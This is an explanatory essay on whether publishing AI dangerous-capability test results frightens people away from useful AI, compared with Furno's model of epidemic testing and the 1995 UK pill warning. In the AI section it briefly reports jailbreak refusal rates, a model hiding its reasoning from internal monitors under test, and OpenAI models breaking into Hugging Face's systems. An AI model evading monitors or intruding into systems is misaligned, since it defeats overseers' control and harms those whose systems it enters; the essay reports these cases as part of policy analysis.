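# Does publishing dangerous AI test results frighten people away from useful AI? A comparison with epidemic testing

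## What are dangerous-capability tests, and who sees the results?

A dangerous-capability test checks whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help a person make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run these tests on their strongest models, usually before release. They publish some of the results in a model report (which they mostly call a "system card" or "model card"), a document released with a new model that covers its abilities, faults and safety tests. The practice is new and depends largely on companies' promises. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting these tests, traces the practice to the companies' own safety policies, commitments companies made to the White House in 2023, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

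### How the tests work

In 2025 Anthropic ran a trial with human participants to test whether its model Claude would bring a person closer to a biological weapon than the internet alone would. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) describes the trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had a version of Claude from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte then graded the plans against a detailed rubric of key steps. Researchers call the gap between the groups "uplift", and a trial of this design an uplift study. This design comes closer than most methods to measuring what worries people, which is what a person can do with the model's help. However, participants only wrote plans, so the trial did not test whether they could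 make or obtain a weapon.

Trials like this are slow and expensive, so model reports rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A biology benchmark may ask the model to work out why a laboratory procedure failed. Developers also use red-teaming, in which specialists question the model freely, follow up on its answers and try to elicit the dangerous behaviour. One of Anthropic's system cards includes all three kinds of test, with long virology tasks, a check on whether the model can get past the screening of DNA orders, red-teaming by experts and a virology uplift trial.

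The cybersecurity example is more recent. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Astra, a model it was about to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company first ran the model on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, or "exploits". Astra scored 100%, so the benchmark could not measure any ability beyond that level. OpenAI also suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, it also found and used two "zero-days", flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about.

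Experts then had Astra attack a browser and an operating system that were both well protected. Astra built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a single file. It also combined several new flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI concluded from all these results that Astra had reached "Critical", the level of cybersecurity ability for which the company requires its strictest precautions.

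### What a model can do and what a user can get

Neither example shows what an ordinary customer can do with the product. Developers add safeguards to keep the model's dangerous abilities from being used. They train the model to refuse certain requests, run filters that monitor conversations and block some of them, and restrict who may use which features.

Anthropic has made the difference unusually visible by releasing one model under two names. According to its June 2026 system card, Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Similarly, OpenAI's published results for Astra came from a version with special access for defensive security work, and the company noted that they did not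 describe the default product. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* told consumers that the default version would help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security, but not with creating exploits.

Developers test models with the safeguards off because safeguards can fail. Users find "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. On OpenAI's own collection of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This large improvement still left about one request in twelve for the other layers of protection to catch. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a developer who reports only results with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone gets round them. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability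 Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) make the same point about outside testers, who may never see how much a model can do if they can test only the commercial product.

Developers link the two measurements with a capability threshold, a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which stronger safeguards are required. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and build working exploits for them with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI first acted on Astra before it was sure the model had reached this level. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the company wrote only that it could not rule this out. It tightened security around the model,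 paused internal work that did not meet the new standard, began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent, and committed to having government agencies and selected safety organisations test it. It later delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

Anthropic had acted on the same kind of doubt a year earlier. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 says the company could not rule out, after biology tests, that the model would give serious help towards making a weapon, so it released the model under stricter protections known as ASL-3. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers a later model, lists these protections: real-time filters, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, manual vetting of any user the company exempts from the filters, and controls against theft of the model. The report says that model has high levels of biology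 and chemistry knowledge, and it puts the overall risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapon at "very low but not negligible". A model can therefore cross a threshold while its developer thinks the danger to the public is small, though this is the developer's own judgement and depends on the safeguards working.

### From the test to the public

The Astra result took about a month to get from the laboratory to talk radio. OpenAI's staff reached their first conclusion on the night of 6 August, and the company announced it the next day. A fuller account followed on 1 September. On 3 September, OpenAI released the model with a long report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and a short version for general readers, *Safety overview* (2026).

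Early news reports led with the limits on access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) described the model's ability straight afterwards, so readers got both. Forlini's (2026) Fortune story, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, gave "hacking concerns" as the reason for the limits. The tone was different three days later in Fadilpašić's (2026) story for the technology site TechRadar, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, whose headline added that the company "releases it anyway". By 8 September the news had reached the website of WBAP, a Dallas talk-radio station, where the headline of *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Is Rolling Out* (2026) ended "With A 'Critical' Cybersecurity Warning".

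None of these headlines is false, but they leave out OpenAI's statements that Astra could do these things "with the right tools and access" and that the company considered the safeguards sufficient for release. "Critical" is the name of a tier in the company's internal framework, but most people who saw it next to the word "warning" would take it to describe the danger to them. Android Central also reported, near the top of its story, that Astra can hide its reasoning from internal monitors. OpenAI did report this, but largely from tests in which its researchers had instructed the model to evade the monitors.

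Something similar happened with the biology result of 2025. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it could not rule out serious help. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told a journalist that a user could try to synthesise something like COVID, and that Anthropic's modelling suggested "this might be possible" (Longterm Wiki carries a copy of the article). The two statements are logically close to equivalent, though they sound different.

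It is hard to tell from the news alone how much of this the public absorbs. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, added that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others. Cybersecurity and bioweapons findings relate most directly to that fear. But concern this widespread has many sources, so nobody can isolate the effect of one model report.

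### The other audiences

A developer discloses test results when it shares them with the public, a government or selected organisations. These audiences want different things from the same finding.

Governments do some of the testing. The system card with the virology trial also lists work by the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart. Lawmakers are also interested. Rep. Ted Lieu's office posted on its website a news story that covered OpenAI's August announcement alongside the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would require companies to be able to shut their models down. Members of Congress had introduced the bill in July, after OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company.

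Outside testers such as the research organisation METR check a developer's claims. Charnock and colleagues found that these testers often get days when they need weeks, and that many can only send the model questions and read its answers. Two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Commentators also check a model report once it is published, though less rigorously. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reviews a document of more than 200 pages, focusing on what had changed since the previous one.

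Some business customers do not rely on the developer's figures when deciding whether to put a model into their products. Anthropic reported that customers with early access to Fable 5 ran their own tests.

For people who defend computer systems, a finding like Astra's can serve as advance warning. The day after the release, ThaiCERT, a Thai cybersecurity response team, told administrators to prepare for changes in AI-driven attacks, in a notice titled in English *Preparing for Impact* (2026). Some defenders also receive details of specific flaws. OpenAI was reporting the two zero-days from its V8 test to the software's maintainers so that they could fix them.

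### Why publish, and what could go wrong

The first argument for publishing test results is that outsiders can check them. A company that tests its own product has an interest in the result, and McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions figures and decades of tobacco research as examples of what can happen when nobody else can see the evidence. They also expect openness about the tests to build trust, and argue that if governments and defenders learn early that a dangerous ability is coming, they can prepare before it is widespread. OpenAI gave another reason in August, saying it thought it was important to be transparent with the public and with the safety and security communities about a possible shift in what models can do.

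McCaslin and colleagues want published evidence to keep governments and others from being too cautious, as well as from not being cautious enough. On that view, a good model report should calm people whenever calm is justified, and publishing such reports would, if anything, help useful AI spread.

There are two different worries about publishing test results. One is that the details may help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, guidance from an association of AI developers, sorts information into what developers can tell the public, what they should share only within trusted networks, and what should stay private, such as the exact way to exploit a particular model. It also warns of "attention hazards", where the mere news that a misuse is possible gives a would-be attacker the idea.

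The other worry is that the news may alarm people who have no wish to hurt anyone and lead them to give up uses of AI that would have done them good. A hospital might shelve a tool that catches errors, or a small firm might decide against software that would have found security flaws in its network.

Developers usually respond to the first worry, that a result might help attackers, by publishing less detail. This does little for the second worry, that results frighten the public, and could make it worse. Under the Forum's guidance, researchers may choose to publish only high-level information, such as the overall level of risk, when a model has crossed a threshold. Attackers learn little from that, but the public sees a single alarming word without the test conditions that would have put it in proportion.

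In Francesco Furno's economic model of epidemics, more testing saves lives but also frightens people into cutting back useful activity, a drop that can be called the fear effect. For AI, the relevant activity is beneficial adoption, meaning use whose benefits exceed its costs, counting the effects on people other than the user. Losing some beneficial adoption would not by itself justify withholding test results, since publishing them may also prompt repairs, stronger safeguards and better decisions. The question is whether publishing findings, even true ones that nobody exaggerates, can reduce beneficial adoption by enough to outweigh the good it does.

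## How can more testing frighten people even as it saves lives?

During an epidemic with many mild cases, nobody can see how many people have the disease. Tests find some of them, and health workers can then isolate them so that they infect fewer others. The results also go into published figures that show the public how bad the outbreak is. Economists who modelled testing in 2020 mostly studied the effect of isolation. *The Testing Multiplier* (Furno, 2021) added the effect of the published figures. Furno wrote the paper as a doctoral student at New York University, and the economics catalogue IDEAS, on its page *Francesco Furno*, lists it only as a working paper.

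### How people in the model judge the danger

The people in the model are afraid of dying from the disease. Their fear depends on the chance of catching it and the chance of dying once infected, and if either is zero, they aren't afraid. They don't know these probabilities, so they estimate both from the published figures.

Perceived lethality is the number of reported deaths divided by the number of detected cases, a ratio that epidemiologists call the case fatality rate. Perceived exposure is the transmission rate of the disease times the share of the population with a detected, active infection. (An infection is active until the person recovers or dies.) The perceived risk of death is the product of the two:

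perceived risk = (reported deaths ÷ detected cases) × (transmission rate × detected active cases ÷ population)

People then decide how much to work:

labour supplied = normal labour × (1 + perceived risk)^(−elasticity)

If the perceived risk is zero, the bracket equals one and people work as usual. The elasticity sets how sharply they cut back on work as the risk rises. It has to be large because the perceived risk is a tiny fraction even in a bad outbreak. Furno uses 1,000 in his main simulations and 5,000 in a version fitted to the COVID-19 virus.

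Leisure follows the same rule as work. Half of all contacts happen at work and half in leisure. When fear makes people cut back on both, output falls, but people also meet less and infect each other less.

The rule applies to people who have mild or no symptoms and are not in isolation. Someone who has just tested positive no longer has an infection to avoid, and works 10% of the normal amount because isolation is 90% effective in the main simulations. People with severe symptoms do not work.

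### What wider testing changes

In the model, doctors test everyone with severe symptoms because they need to know what they are treating. The government decides how many further tests to pay for. These go first to people with mild symptoms and then, if any are left, to people with no symptoms.

Wider testing lowers a disease's perceived lethality by adding mild cases to the count. In the main simulated disease, 30% of infections are severe and 15% of those end in death. Nobody dies of a milder infection, so the true lethality is 4.5%. If doctors test only severe cases, the figures include every death but leave out most survivors, and deaths per detected case rise towards 15%.

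Two neighbouring Italian regions showed this pattern in early 2020. Lombardy followed national guidance and tested mainly people with severe symptoms. In Veneto, the microbiologist Andrea Crisanti persuaded the regional government to test anyone with even mild symptoms, as well as their contacts. Veneto had fewer deaths per detected case, and a smaller share of its tests came back positive. Furno's simulations reproduce both differences, which is good evidence that he has modelled the testing realistically. The comparison does not show whether people reacted to the figures as he assumes.

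Deaths per detected case can also be too low. People die days or weeks after infection, so early in an outbreak some of those who will die have been counted as cases but not yet as deaths. In the summary of a later paper on the case fatality rate, Furno concludes that the ratio starts below the true lethality, later rises above it, and approaches it as testing expands.

Wider testing also finds more active cases, which makes people think they are more exposed to the disease. These people were already infected, but the public did not know about them.

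The model also includes containment, which means isolating people who test positive. The true chance of infection depends on how many infectious people are still moving around. Each detected case reduces that number, so over the following weeks fewer people catch the infection and testing has fewer cases to find. This lowers perceived exposure again, but only if testing finds enough people to slow the epidemic. A small programme may find many cases without slowing it much.

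### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. A city has 1,000,000 people. So far 20,000 have caught the disease, 10,000 of them still have it, and 200 have died. The transmission rate is 0.3, the elasticity is 1,000, and the authorities report every death.

| What testing has found | Detected cases | Perceived lethality | Perceived exposure | Perceived risk of death | Cut in labour |
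|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of all infections | 2,000 | 10% | 0.03% | 0.00003 | 3.0% |
| 50% of all infections, past and present | 10,000 | 2% | 0.15% | 0.00003 | 3.0% |
| 50% of active infections, 10% of past ones | 6,000 | 3.3% | 0.15% | 0.00005 | 4.9% |

Between the first two rows, the number of infected people that testing finds rises fivefold, but the perceived risk doesn't change. The disease looks one-fifth as deadly and five times as common, so the two changes cancel out. Full detection would also give 0.00003. As long as testing finds the same share of past and present infections, people estimate the overall risk correctly, even if that share is small and they misjudge how deadly and how common the disease is.

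The last row is closer to what happens when a city suddenly expands testing. The tests detect only current infections, so they miss people who have already recovered undetected. The count of active cases rises fivefold, while the count of all cases only triples. Perceived exposure therefore rises by a larger factor than perceived lethality falls, and the perceived risk of death goes up by two thirds. At an elasticity of 5,000, the cut in labour would grow from 13.9% to 22.1%.

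Meanwhile the city has become safer. If isolation is 90% effective, finding 1,000 active cases leaves the equivalent of 9,100 infectious people in circulation, and finding 5,000 leaves 5,500. If nobody changed their behaviour, about 2,700 people would catch the disease the next day with 1,000 cases found, and about 1,600 with 5,000 found. People become more frightened even though their chance of infection falls by about 40%, partly because they judge their exposure by the number of detected cases, and those are the people in isolation.

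The overshoot fades if testing stays at the higher level, because detected cases gradually make up a larger share of all infections to date. In Furno's simulations, testing doesn't expand suddenly, since the government fixes the extra capacity on the first day. The two detection rates still diverge, because a fixed number of tests covers many of the people with symptoms when the outbreak is small but only a few at its peak.

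### What the simulations found

Each simulation follows 50,000 people for 350 days, starting from 50 infections. A second disease with similar symptoms also circulates, so nobody can recognise the new one without a test. A test costs $25, takes a day to give a result and misses a quarter of infections. Without extra testing, the epidemic costs about 15% of a year's output.

Furno's "testing multiplier" is the change in economic output for each extra dollar spent on tests. In the baseline, output rises on average by more than a dollar per dollar of testing at every scale he tried, from 0.016% of people without severe symptoms per day to 64%. Comparing three levels of testing shows why. When the government goes from no extra testing to testing 1.2% of people a day, perceived exposure rises because the tests reveal more infections than isolation prevents. At 15% a day, perceived exposure is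 lower than at 1.2% because isolation has shrunk the epidemic. Perceived lethality falls at both steps, by enough to lower the overall perceived risk each time.

These are averages, and single runs at small scale vary enormously, mostly because the testing budget is tiny compared with economic output. Testing 0.016% of the population means testing eight people a day, which costs about $70,000 over the whole period, while the same population would normally produce about $3 billion. If one simulated epidemic happens to reduce output by one percentage point more than another, the difference is more than 400 times the testing budget. Some runs therefore show large losses from testing even in the baseline.

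Testing usually improves the public finances too, because more output brings in more tax and fewer people need expensive treatment. Only very large testing programmes add to the deficit, and by less than the tests cost.

Furno changed one feature of the disease at a time to find out whether the average multiplier could turn negative. One variant spreads faster, with a transmission rate of 0.475 instead of 0.275, another kills 1% of severe cases instead of 15%, and in a third each infection lasts 15 days longer. The average multiplier can fall below zero, but only when the government tests a small share of people each day. With large-scale testing, it is positive for every version of the disease. Infections fall steadily as testing grows, even where testing lowers output, and deaths fall roughly in proportion.

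Furno attributes the losses to small programmes that fail to contain the epidemic but still detect more cases, which raises perceived exposure. This explanation fits the fast-spreading disease well but is less convincing for the milder one. Furno argues that wider testing can do little to lower perceived lethality when lethality is already low. However, perceived risk is perceived exposure multiplied by perceived lethality, so the proportional change matters. Testing everyone would cut deaths per detected case from 1% to 0.3%, the same proportion as the fall from 15% to 4.5% in the baseline.

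A negative multiplier may partly reflect work lost to isolation, so it does not measure the effect of fear alone. People with mild infections who test positive lose nine tenths of their working time to isolation, whereas without a test they would have kept working. The multiplier combines this loss with the loss caused by fear. If a disease is so mild that few people stay home out of fear, the loss from isolation is large by comparison.

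In the baseline, more accurate, faster and cheaper tests all raise the multiplier, as does stricter isolation. But where more testing lowers output, cheaper tests lower it further, because each dollar buys more testing.

The paper's best-known claim is that small-scale testing might "stoke fear" and deepen a recession. Furno shows that this can happen with some diseases, but it is not the expected result for COVID-19 in his simulations, where the multiplier is positive on average in the version fitted to SARS-CoV-2 and the United States. He also says that he did not aim to describe any actual epidemic.

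Kellogg Insight's *The Wrong Way to Ramp Up COVID-19 Testing* (2020) describes a model by other economists, Martin Eichenbaum, Sergio Rebelo and Mathias Trabandt, in which testing can backfire unless governments combine it with "smart containment". In their model, people learn only about their own health from a test, not about the state of the epidemic, so alarming statistics cannot be what makes testing backfire. In both models, whether more testing helps the economy depends heavily on what happens to the people who test positive.

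### Did Americans cut back when the figures worsened?

Furno checked his formula against US data from January to September 2020. For each state and week, he calculated the perceived risk of death from reported cases and deaths, counting new cases from the previous 14 days as active. He then compared this risk with two measures of activity based on people's movements, one from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas and one from Google's records of trips to workplaces.

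Activity was lower where and when the perceived risk was higher. This correlation could arise because some states are always less busy than others, or because the whole country shut down in the same weeks. So he added state effects, which remove lasting differences between states, and time effects, which remove whatever happened nationwide in a given week. In the Dallas regression, with both sets of effects and 1,530 state-week observations, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived exposure was associated with a fall of about a tenth of a standard deviation in activity. The estimate for perceived lethality was a third as large and was not statistically significant. The Google data gave almost the same result.

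The county data included 90,599 county-week observations, enough to compare counties within the same state in the same week. This matters because states issued most lockdown orders, and a statewide order cannot explain why one county was less active than another in the same state. Perceived exposure and perceived lethality both predicted lower activity in this comparison, but the effects were small, about 0.03 and 0.02 standard deviations.

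Furno overstates the strength of the link by writing that perceived risk "explains" between 35% and 50% of the fall in activity when time effects are left out. Those percentages are standardised coefficients, which measure how far activity moves when the risk moves by one standard deviation. The same regressions account for between 15% and 25% of the variation.

Furno's choice of elasticity calls for similar caution. The SARS-CoV-2 simulations use 5,000, which comes from a regression without time effects. Adding them lowers the estimate to about 1,200. Furno defends the larger number by arguing that he needs a state's full reaction, and time effects leave only its reaction relative to other states. That is a fair reason, but without time effects the regression also counts everything else that kept Americans at home in the same weeks, such as national guidance.

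Furno thinks it unlikely that the link runs the other way, from activity to risk, because infections took a long time to show up in the figures. Busier places should also have had more infection, and he found the opposite. A hidden common cause is harder to exclude. Some counties issued their own orders, and people in a badly hit county may have stayed at home because a neighbour was in hospital, without looking at the statistics.

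There is good independent evidence that fear kept more customers away than the law did. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, found that visits to American businesses fell by 60 percentage points, of which legal restrictions explained only 7. The fall began before the orders did and was closely tied to the number of COVID-19 deaths in the county. Customers also moved from large, busy shops to smaller, quieter ones.

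The fear effect depends on people responding to cases as well as deaths. Economists often assume that people respond to deaths. If they responded only to deaths, wider testing would calm them, because testing that works reduces deaths, and the fear effect would mostly disappear. The county data give some support to the idea that people also respond to cases. When Furno put reported cases, reported deaths and his own measure into one regression, cases had the largest estimate and deaths had no clear effect. At state level, though, his measure did better than the plain count of cases.

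These regressions support the link between perceived risk and activity, but they don't test the central claim that more testing can raise perceived risk. The rest of the argument relies on simulations. Testing the claim with data would require places that expanded testing for reasons unrelated to the epidemic, and a measure of perceived risk there before and after.

### Separate figures for young and old

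Much of the alarm in the model comes from average fatality rates that are far from almost everyone's actual risk. COVID-19 was far more dangerous to older people, and in the SARS-CoV-2 version of the model it kills 0.2% of infected people under 65 and 7.4% of those over 65. Furno compares a government that publishes one case fatality rate for the whole population with one that uses the same test results to publish a separate rate for each age group.

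With a single death rate for all ages, young people overestimate their risk of dying and old people underestimate theirs. The young, who make up about 84% of the population and produce most of its output, stay at home more than their own risk warrants, while the old do not protect themselves enough. With separate rates for young and old, the young return to work and the old withdraw. Total infections rise because the young meet more people, but deaths fall. Separate rates cut output losses by up to 50% and deaths by up to 30% compared with the single rate.

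This gain comes from reporting the same tests differently. Fewer old people die than under the single rate, but more young people catch the disease and die of it. The old still cannot protect themselves completely, because three quarters of their contacts are with the young.

Separate figures do not help the economy in every epidemic. Furno swapped the two death rates so that the disease mostly killed the young, roughly imitating the 1918 influenza. Separate figures still reduced deaths, but output fell slightly further because the most productive people learned they were in danger and stayed at home. Accurate information reassured some people in one epidemic and alarmed them in the other, but it saved lives in both.

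The size of the gain depends on an extreme comparison. With pooled figures, everyone in the model believes that the danger is the same at every age, which Furno himself calls "certainly a stretch". Real people know something about age and risk from other sources, but they can still be badly wrong. *Association of COVID-19 Risk Misperceptions With Household Isolation in the United States* reports that respondents to American surveys in the summer of 2020 thought people under 55 accounted for 43% of COVID-19 deaths, when the true share was 7%. This supports the idea that the young overestimated their risk. It also suggests that publishing separate figures is not enough to correct the mistake, since the researchers relied on figures by age to show that the answers were wrong.

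### Do people read the figures this way?

Furno assumes the beliefs in his model rather than basing them on what people told him. His agents take the raw counts at face value, without accounting for the number of tests behind a rise in cases or the infections that testing missed. He acknowledges that this "takes a strong stance" on where people get their information, and calls it a first attempt.

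Some surveys fit the assumption about lethality well. *Know your epidemic, know your response* reports that in mid-March 2020, Americans on average put the chance of dying from an infection at 14%. This was more than ten times the common estimates, but close to the death rate among people who had tested positive in places like Lombardy, where only the sickest got a test. We would expect such an answer if people took the case fatality rate from the news.

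Answers varied widely around that average, however. Almost a quarter of respondents put the chance at zero, and a further 40% put it at 10% or less. Overestimates may also have little to do with statistics. British respondents in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* often estimated that an infected person with no risk factors had a 5% to 20% chance of dying. The researchers suspected that people dreaded the disease because it was new and constantly in the news, and that some chose the middle of the scale to mean an average risk. More testing would do little to change either tendency.

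The evidence on perceived exposure is less clear. In the model, people under narrow testing underestimate how common infection is, which is consistent with a Dutch survey. In *Behavioral biases and heuristics in perceptions of COVID‐19 risks and prevention decisions*, 45% of respondents put their chance of infection in the next year at one in 1,000 or lower, when about 5% of the population had already had the virus. But in August 2023, Japanese respondents overestimated their risk, putting their chance of infection within a month at 9.65% on average, when the true figure turned out to be about 2.7%.

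The Japanese survey included an experiment that bears more directly on the model. Chiba, Haganuma and colleagues (2026), in *COVID-19 risk perceptions after the end of the public health emergency*, asked 5,000 people for their perceived risk, showed most of them a real news item, and asked again. Three of the four items were pessimistic, such as a warning from a hospital in Okinawa that the medical system might collapse. None of them changed the average answer by more than 0.63 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. But a similar experiment in April of the same year, involving four of the same researchers, found that a pessimistic outlook had large effects.

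The Japanese government had officially ended the emergency in between. The researchers think this may have made people less responsive to news, though they note that the April text was also gloomier. The news items described the outbreak in words and gave no new counts, so the experiment does not test the formula. It does count against a fixed link between news and fear, which the model assumes by having the same figures frighten people as much on the last day as on the first.

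People may also watch a different number from the model's agents, who follow active cases. *Interpreting time-series COVID data* (Harman, Weinhardt and colleagues, 2021) points out that the public usually saw daily new cases, and that people relax when these begin to fall, even though active cases are then at their highest. A sudden expansion of testing shows up in daily new cases at once, so people who watch that number might become alarmed sooner than the model's agents and calm down sooner.

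Others pay attention only to totals. *Numeracy and COVID-19* describes "denominator neglect", the habit of comparing counts without asking how many people or chances they are out of, and notes that the media encouraged it by reporting total numbers of cases. These readers notice that cases have risen but may never work out that deaths per case have fallen. Wider testing would frighten them more than it frightens people in the model, because their estimate of how deadly the disease is would not fall to offset the rise in cases.

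Furno tried to show that his result does not depend on the particular beliefs he assumed people hold. In an alternative version of his model, people gradually learn the disease's true lethality from other sources. They use it to estimate total infections from the number of deaths, then multiply the active cases by the ratio of total infections to detected cases. Testing could still reduce output, and he concludes that his insight is more general than it may appear.

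This check is weaker than it looks because its algebra reduces to the original formula. Someone who believes the disease is half as deadly will infer twice as many infections from the same deaths, and the two changes cancel. In the last row of the worked example, people who know that lethality is 1% infer 20,000 infections from the 200 deaths. Testing has detected 6,000, so they multiply the 5,000 known active cases by 3.3 and get about 16,700, when there are actually 10,000. Their perceived risk is still 0.00005. The alternative version moves the mistake from lethality to exposure without changing behaviour. Behaviour would change if people noticed that testing had just expanded and made a smaller correction to the count of active cases.

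### What output leaves out

The multiplier measures economic output, and a companion measure tracks the government's deficit. Both include the value of the lives that testing saves only through the work people do and the cost of their treatment. Furno reports infections and deaths separately and does not combine them with output into a measure of welfare (total benefits to everyone minus total harms). A negative multiplier therefore means that the economy produced less. Whether people were worse off also depends on how much the avoided infections and deaths are worth.

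The difference is especially large here because fear also protects people in the model. When Furno made his agents react more strongly to the same perceived risk, output fell further, but fewer people ultimately caught the disease. An older person who stops going to a crowded workplace earns less, but may live longer and infects fewer colleagues. The multiplier counts only the lost earnings, so it treats that decision the same as a young person's decision to stay home because of a death rate that applies to other people.

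## Have true health warnings made people give up things that protected them?

Furno's result comes mostly from simulation, so it needs to be tested against real events, such as health warnings. Regulators sometimes announce a true danger in a product that also protects people, and records of prescriptions, births and deaths then show how people responded. These warnings can test only one part of his argument, that true bad news can make people give up something useful, because they did not come from wider testing of the public.

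### The British pill warning of 1995

On 19 October 1995 the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that "third-generation" contraceptive pills, which contained the hormone gestodene or desogestrel, carried about twice the risk of blood clots in the veins of older pills. It advised women to finish their current packet and then talk to their doctor.

Officials tried to reach doctors before the public. Hansard (1996), the record of the British Parliament, shows that they posted 190,000 letters the day before the announcement and planned a press notice for the afternoon. But broadcasters began asking questions at nine in the morning, so the health department moved the announcement to noon, in time for the lunchtime news. The Independent's *Abortions rise by 8 per cent after contraceptive pill scare* reports that some doctors heard about the warning from the media and could not advise their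 patients.

The government estimated that about 15 in every 100,000 women on an older pill had a clot each year, compared with about 30 on a newer one. The European medicines regulator later reviewed the evidence in EMEA's *Combined oral contraceptives and venous thromboembolism* (2001) and gave slightly higher figures:

| Group | Clots |
|---|---|
| Women aged 15–44 not taking a pill | 5–10 per 100,000 a year |
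| Women taking an older pill | about 20 per 100,000 a year |
| Women taking a newer pill | 30–40 per 100,000 a year |
| Pregnant women | about 60 per 100,000 pregnancies |

Between 1% and 2% of these clots are fatal. EMEA calculated that if a million women took newer pills instead of older ones, one to four more of them would die each year. It saw no reason for anyone to stop taking a pill she already used.

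The warning was true, or close to it, although some accounts treat the episode as a false alarm. Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health information and health outcomes*, write that later evidence disproved the original findings. But EMEA considered that kind of evidence, including several re-analyses of the data, and still put the risk at 1.5 to 2 times that of the older pills.

### What "twice the risk" leaves out

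A relative risk compares one group's risk with another's, while an absolute risk is the chance that the harm occurs. Gigerenzer (2009), in *Making sense of health statistics*, gives the absolute risks behind the pill warning. Out of every 7,000 women, one had a clot on the older pills and two on the newer ones, so the relative increase was 100% and the absolute increase was 1 in 7,000. The committee could have used the same words if the starting risk had been 1 in 10, and stopping at once might then have been sensible.

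The same figures also support the headline that older pills halve the risk. Ann Furedi, director of the charity Birth Control Trust, argued that the health department could have presented the research as good news, The Independent's *Health* reported a few years later.

Gigerenzer believes that absolute figures would have prevented the panic. That is plausible, but nobody tested both versions on the public. The public may also have been given absolute figures, since The Independent's *The risks of telling all* reports that the committee announced a rate of clots per 10,000 women. If so, the word "twice" got much more attention than the rate.

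Doctors may not have been able to explain the number correctly either. Gigerenzer describes a study of 150 gynaecologists, a third of whom misunderstood the statement that breast screening cuts deaths by 25%. Most of those thought that screening 1,000 women would save 250 of them, when the best estimate is about one.

### How many pregnancies followed

Most women changed pills instead of giving up the pill. Martin, Hilton and Kerry (1997), in *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use*, examined the records of 100 general practices. Six months after the warning, the proportion of women with a prescription for any pill had fallen by only 3.5%. Among pill users, the share on newer pills had dropped from 53.4% to 18.1%, while the share on older pills had risen from 20.1% to 48.4%. Women on the pill at the time of the warning were no more likely to have stopped taking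 it six months later than pill users were over the same period a year earlier.

Prescription figures don't show short gaps in pill use, though, and a woman can become pregnant during a short gap. If she threw away her packet on the evening of the announcement and collected a different pill three weeks later, the six-month figures would show only a switch. Martin and colleagues warned that a pill can fail if a woman changes types incorrectly. A survey in Bristol found that 12% stopped at once, while the abortion provider BPAS put the figure at 41%, as The Independent reported. The BPAS respondents were probably women whose contraception had already failed, so the Bristol figure is likely to be closer to the truth.

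The best evidence on the pregnancies comes from Del Bono and colleagues. They compared the change in conceptions after October 1995 with the change after October 1994, allowing for the season and the mother's age. Over the five months after the warning, conceptions were about 7% higher than expected, abortions about 9% higher and births 6–7% higher. When they repeated the comparison for years without a warning, they found no jump in 1996 or 1997, and in 1993 only a small, unstable one in conceptions and none in abortions. It is hard to think of anything else that could have raised conceptions in that winter alone, so the evidence that the warning caused the rise is strong.

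The increases were largest among younger women and in poorer areas. Conceptions rose by 8% to 11% among women under 30, but by a statistically insignificant 3% among those aged 36 or over. Births rose by 8.3% in the most deprived quarter of areas and by 5% to 6% elsewhere.

The totals are less certain than the percentages. Laurance (1997), in *Health*, reported an official study that estimated 30,000 extra conceptions and 10,000 extra abortions. Gigerenzer gives 13,000 extra abortions in the following year, a figure from Furedi, whose charity had publicly called the scare a "fiasco". Abortions in England and Wales rose by about 13,500 in 1996, so her figure would mean the warning caused nearly the whole increase. The Family Planning Association said at the time that the scare contributed but was not solely to blame. As a rough check, women in England and Wales had about 157,000 abortions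 in 1994, and a 9% rise lasting five months would add about 6,000. The official 10,000 is possible if the effect continued for some months after that, but 13,000 looks high.

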